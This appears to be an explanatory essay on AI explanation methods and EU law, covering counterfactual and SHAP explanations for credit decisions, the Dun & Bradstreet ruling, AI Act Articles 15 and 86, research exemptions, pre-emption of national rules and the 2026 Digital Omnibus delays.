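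On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Many of these depended on the choice of model. They trained two models with similar accuracy (76% and 74%) and chose a typical person for whom both made the same decision. Fewer than half of the changes that would have reversed the first model's decision also reversed the second's.

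Feature rankings varied in the same way. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could give different explanations for the same prediction. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for a model trained on random labels. In an artificial example, changing only the reference group shifted almost all the weight from one feature to another.

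These illustrations show that a bank would have room to choose even if it used respectable methods correctly. They do not measure how often real banks mislead their customers.

#### Why an inspector would not need the explanations

One remedy would be to let an independent examiner check the bank's explanations. To find out whether an explanation relates to the model at all, she must be able to submit invented applicants and observe the model's decisions. But she could then test for discrimination directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women with similar finances, and the explanations would add nothing to that test. With access to the source code and training data, she could catch crude manipulation, but she still could not determine which of several sound explanations is correct.

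Bordt and colleagues concluded that lawmakers had to decide whether their goal was full explanations or accountability. Requiring full explanations for high-risk systems would mean that banks had to use models simple enough for people to understand directly. Outside testing might be a better way to achieve accountability, although it takes money and skilled staff.

Later work suggests that checking is even harder. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), Robi Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that an auditor who can see only decisions and their explanations may need an enormous number of queries to find out whether the explanations are consistent with the model, especially when each person's data has many features. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing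 at predicting how a model would respond to a change in someone's data.

#### The case for counterfactuals

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in 2017 that counterfactual explanations could help people understand, contest and change decisions without forcing companies to reveal their models. Mr Smith can learn that another €10,000 would have been enough without knowing how the software works.

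Bordt and colleagues answered that there are too many counterfactuals and no principled way to choose among them, so the bank gets to choose. This is a strong answer if Mr Smith wants to contest the refusal, because the bank is unlikely to volunteer the postcode. It is weaker if he only wants a loan next year, because the statement about his income is true of the model the bank used to refuse him, and he can act on it as long as the bank keeps that model.

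### What the law now requires

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR and expected the Court of Justice to settle what the regulation requires for automated decisions. The Court largely settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a copy of the algorithm is not enough.

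The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual, which supports Wachter and her colleagues' view of what a company may offer. But a company that withholds something as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This gives an outsider some of the access that Bordt and colleagues thought necessary, though only in disputes and without a duty to test the model.

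Mr Smith could rely on this judgment if the software alone decided his case. If a bank employee made the decision with the software's help, Article 86 of the AI Act may cover him instead. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit checks, when the decision seriously affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The Act does not prescribe a method, so a bank could still use LIME or SHAP. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules on which the right depends.

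Public bodies have an older and broader duty to give reasons for their decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes it on the EU administration, whether or not software was used. The reasons must allow the person affected to decide whether to challenge the decision, and a court to review it. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022), by Melanie Fink and Finck, discusses such requirements in the context of automated public administration. A list of the features that influenced a model's output, such as one based on SHAP scores, would rarely satisfy this duty. If a public authority refused someone a grant, it would have to identify the rule it applied and the facts that led to the refusal, and SHAP scores don't identify the rule.

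## The EU AI Act: what it requires and what it takes from member states

*The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Finck, 2026) goes through the AI Act's 113 articles in order, including the right to an explanation. Lawyers use a commentary like this to apply a particular provision. For instance, an employer who wants software to detect employees' moods would look up Article 5's ban on emotion recognition at work to learn what its terms mean and how it fits with other EU law. Courts have had little chance to interpret the Act, so for now readers depend heavily on such books.

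The commentary has almost 750 pages of text. The introduction covers the Act's history, theories of regulation and geopolitics, and the other 13 chapters each cover one chapter of the Act. Finck gives nearly 290 numbered paragraphs to the definitions and nearly 900 to high-risk systems. General-purpose models, which get more public attention, take up a small fraction of that. She wrote about 30 paragraphs on the Scientific Panel, which she joined in June 2026.

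### A new X-ray machine

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck examined what this means for the people who build such systems.

The AI Act treats unintended failures and deliberate attacks separately. Article 15(4) requires robustness against errors, faults and inconsistencies. For example, a hospital's software for finding tumours in chest X-rays might start to miss them because a new X-ray machine produces slightly different images from those the model learned from. Article 15(5) deals with cybersecurity, which would cover an intruder who makes the software overlook a tumour by altering a few pixels in a patient's X-ray, too few for a doctor to notice. Machine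 learning researchers use the word "robustness" for both problems and call the second kind "adversarial".

The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity more broadly, to include accidents as well as attacks. A system certified under that Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the certificate covers that requirement. Nolte and colleagues thought this link suggested that the broader definition applies to the AI Act too, although Article 15 itself uses the narrower one. If the maker of the X-ray software had a certificate that covered accidental failures, it would not know whether its work on those failures also counted towards robustness.

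The 2019 ethics guidelines, on which the Act builds, treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft, but recital 27 of the final Act still includes it under robustness.

Unclear terms are one of four general problems that Nolte and colleagues found in Article 15. Another is that the Act regulates whole systems, while researchers mostly test models. Besides its model, the hospital's system includes a database, a network connection and a program that prepares the images. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring each component to be assessed separately, after which the developer combines the results to assess the whole system. They did not say how to do this when one component's safeguards affect another's.

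A further problem is that researchers usually measure robustness by how far accuracy falls when the data change, so the result depends on the measure of accuracy, which the Act leaves to the developer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have tumours. With the old machine, the software finds 45 of them and raises no false alarms, so it is right about 99.5% of patients. With the new one, it finds only 25 but is still right about 97.5%. By that measure the software is robust, although it now finds 50% of tumours instead of 90%. Nolte and colleagues warned of "robustness hacking", which means choosing whichever measure gives the best result.

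The fourth problem is that the Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent". One could measure how much the software's accuracy varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable, and how much is acceptable depends on the use.

The required level of protection also differs, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggested that developers have more control over accidents than over attacks. This is plausible for a programming error but less so for the X-ray machine, since the hospital chose to buy it.

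They also proposed a test for whether a weakness is specific to AI, since Article 15 requires particular measures against such weaknesses. A weakness is specific to AI if replacing the model with rules written by people would remove it. The altered pixels would probably meet this test, but a stolen password would not.

#### General-purpose models

Article 55 sets different rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Providers of these models must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity, including against theft of the model and attempts to get around its safety measures. Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty to make the models robust against accidental failures. They suspected that this gap resulted from the political negotiations, since the first draft of the Act did not cover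 these models.

If a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, it must ensure that the whole system meets Article 15, which narrows the gap. But the company may know little about how the model was made.

Nolte and colleagues also asked whether "adequate" is a lower standard than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. The English words suggest it might be, but the German, French, Spanish and Italian texts each use a single word for both. The researchers left the answer, along with most of the measures and thresholds, to technical standards and Commission guidelines.

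### When a research project is exempt

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and they can stay exempt for as long as that is their only purpose. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development for any purpose before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

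Suppose a university developed the X-ray software with a company that hopes to sell it:

- While the partners train the model on stored images, Article 2(8) protects them. Article 2(6) may not, because the company's plans make it hard to argue that research is the sole purpose.
- When doctors try the software on patients, the partners probably lose the protection of Article 2(8), because this is a real-world test. They then need Article 2(6), which the company's involvement has put in doubt, or have to follow the Act's own rules for such tests.
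- When the company starts to sell the software, neither exemption covers the product.

Other steps are harder to classify. The university may want to put the model online so that other researchers can check its results. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) explain that a system is on the market once someone first makes it available commercially. A free download can count as commercial under the Act, and the partner's interest makes this more likely here. The university hospital might also use the software on its own patients without ever selling it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sees a case for applying the Act as soon as a developer deploys a system internally.

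Finck wrote about the Act's research exemptions in a 2025 editorial for *GRUR International*, an intellectual property journal. According to the University of Tübingen, she considers them ambiguous and hard to apply, so researchers cannot be sure when their work falls under the Act. She doubts that this "lost research exemption" gives researchers the safe space lawmakers intended, and calls for clearer guidance.

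Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn scientists that the Act's duties could apply to them in more cases than they expect, and that its documentation and compliance requirements could hinder science. Both lead groups at the institute that Finck co-directs, so their agreement with her is not quite independent.

Companies do a great deal of AI research, so there is good reason not to make the exemptions too generous. If a commercial aim made no difference, a company could put a product into use and call it an experiment. Guidance could still settle simpler questions, such as whether a university may publish a model that a company helped fund.

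### How the Act can bar national rules

In *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, Finck argues that the Act's main effect is probably to take away the member states' power to regulate AI themselves. Most people discuss the Act in terms of the duties it creates.

Finck concludes that the AI Act deregulates far more than it regulates. Its definition of an AI system is very broad, but most systems that meet it are neither banned nor high-risk and are subject to at most a few duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. According to recital 1, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. If the Act imposes maximum harmonisation across this whole field, member states cannot add rules even where the EU has made none.

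Software that advises landlords on what rent to charge is not on the Act's high-risk list. If a member state required developers to have it tested every year by an independent expert, they could object that the EU has already decided which AI systems need such checks and that theirs is not among them. A rent cap would be less open to this objection, because it applies however the landlord arrives at the figure.

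This leaves less room for the local differences that Finck defended in her work on fragmentation. Bonn could justify its ban on the laser game because the EU had not harmonised the rules on such games. Where the EU has fully harmonised the rules, a state can no longer justify its own rule in that way. The treaties still allow narrow exceptions, which need the Commission's approval.

Finck thinks the Act's real purpose is to stop national rules from dividing the internal market, at a time of growing geopolitical tension, and that people should debate its future on that basis. She does not object to harmonisation. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the concern about pre-emption before her article, warning in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the draft could displace legitimate national AI policy.

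#### The case for more national room

The Act leaves member states some powers. They may protect workers more strictly when employers use AI, and they may restrict remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, more than the Act does. A national authority can also act against a particular high-risk system that meets every requirement but still proves dangerous. General national laws also appear to remain in force. When the EU banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, it stated that prosecutors could still use national criminal law against the same conduct.

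One could also read the Act as occupying a narrower field. Article 1 lists what the Act contains, including bans, requirements for high-risk systems and some transparency rules. On this reading, states remain free to act on matters outside the list. Recital 1 weighs against this. Recitals explain a law and are not binding on their own, but the Court of Justice gives them considerable weight, so Finck's reading seems the stronger one for national rules aimed at AI as such. It is weaker for laws that apply whether or not someone uses AI.

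Other scholars give more weight to fundamental rights than Finck, who puts the internal market first. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety law and fundamental rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two.

Melanie Fink, who had written with Finck about automated administration, argued in *The Hidden Reach of the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Act extends EU public power into the work of national authorities that use AI to allocate benefits or assess visa applications. Member states lose some freedom as a result, but people may gain protection, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds national authorities when they apply EU law.

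### What Finck says about innovation

Finck's public comments on the Act are milder than her academic work. In ZEISS's *Interview with Professor Michèle Finck*, she called reducing risk to build public trust "one explicit objective" of the Act. She said good regulation should both protect society and encourage innovation, and pointed to the Act's instruments for regulatory experiments. The best known are "sandboxes", in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The foundation that owns ZEISS also funds her chair, and the interview contains no hard questions about what the rules cost companies.

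She told ZEISS that law sometimes follows a technology, as with the early internet, and sometimes prepares for it, as with automated driving. She cited the Act's rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk as an example of foresight. That is only partly right, since lawmakers added the chapter on these models during the negotiations. She also said the EU had regulated data "more heavily than virtually any other jurisdiction on Earth", and presented this as leadership.

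She has also discussed AI regulation, and how to explain it to the public, with the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, at an event attended by executives from Bosch and SAP.

### The Act in December 2026

Shortly before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The main dates are now:

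| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that creates sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a sandbox |
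| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as credit checks and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, and the newest prohibition took effect this month. Providers of older systems that generate images, sound or text had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial.

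The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards matter because a company that follows an approved standard can presume that it meets the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how providers manage quality, appeared only in October 2026.

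Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and the EU has only gained time. But the changes go beyond dates. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, whereas the old text required them to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, which determines whether some AI in products counts as high-risk, and moves machinery out of the Act's main regime and into its own sector's law.

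Article 15 will apply to the X-ray software from August 2028. If the company sells the same model before then, it can keep selling it without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Commission may also limit Article 15 for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well, and has until August 2027 to specify which products.

The omnibus leaves largely open the questions that Nolte and colleagues raised about Article 15. It repeats in the AI Act a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products. Under this rule, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those of Article 15. But the Cyber Resilience Act uses the broad 2019 definition of cybersecurity, so the mismatch now arises there too. That law does not cover medical devices, so the maker of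 the X-ray software cannot use the rule.

The European Parliament and Council left both research exemptions unchanged but extended the Act's scheme for real-world testing to AI in regulated products. This could help the university and its partner once they want to try the software on patients, though they would still have to follow medical device law.

Finck's commentary already needs updating on these points. Its table of contents follows the 2024 text and has no entries for the new Article 4a, on using sensitive data to find and correct bias, or the new Article 60a, on real-world tests of AI in products such as machinery.

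The amendments strengthen her argument about pre-emption. The Commission's AI Office takes over from national authorities as sole supervisor of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The amendments also delay the high-risk duties for a bank's credit software until December 2027, and probably Mr Smith's right to an explanation under Article 86. A member state that wanted to fill the gap with its own rules would have to argue that the Act does not yet pre-empt them.
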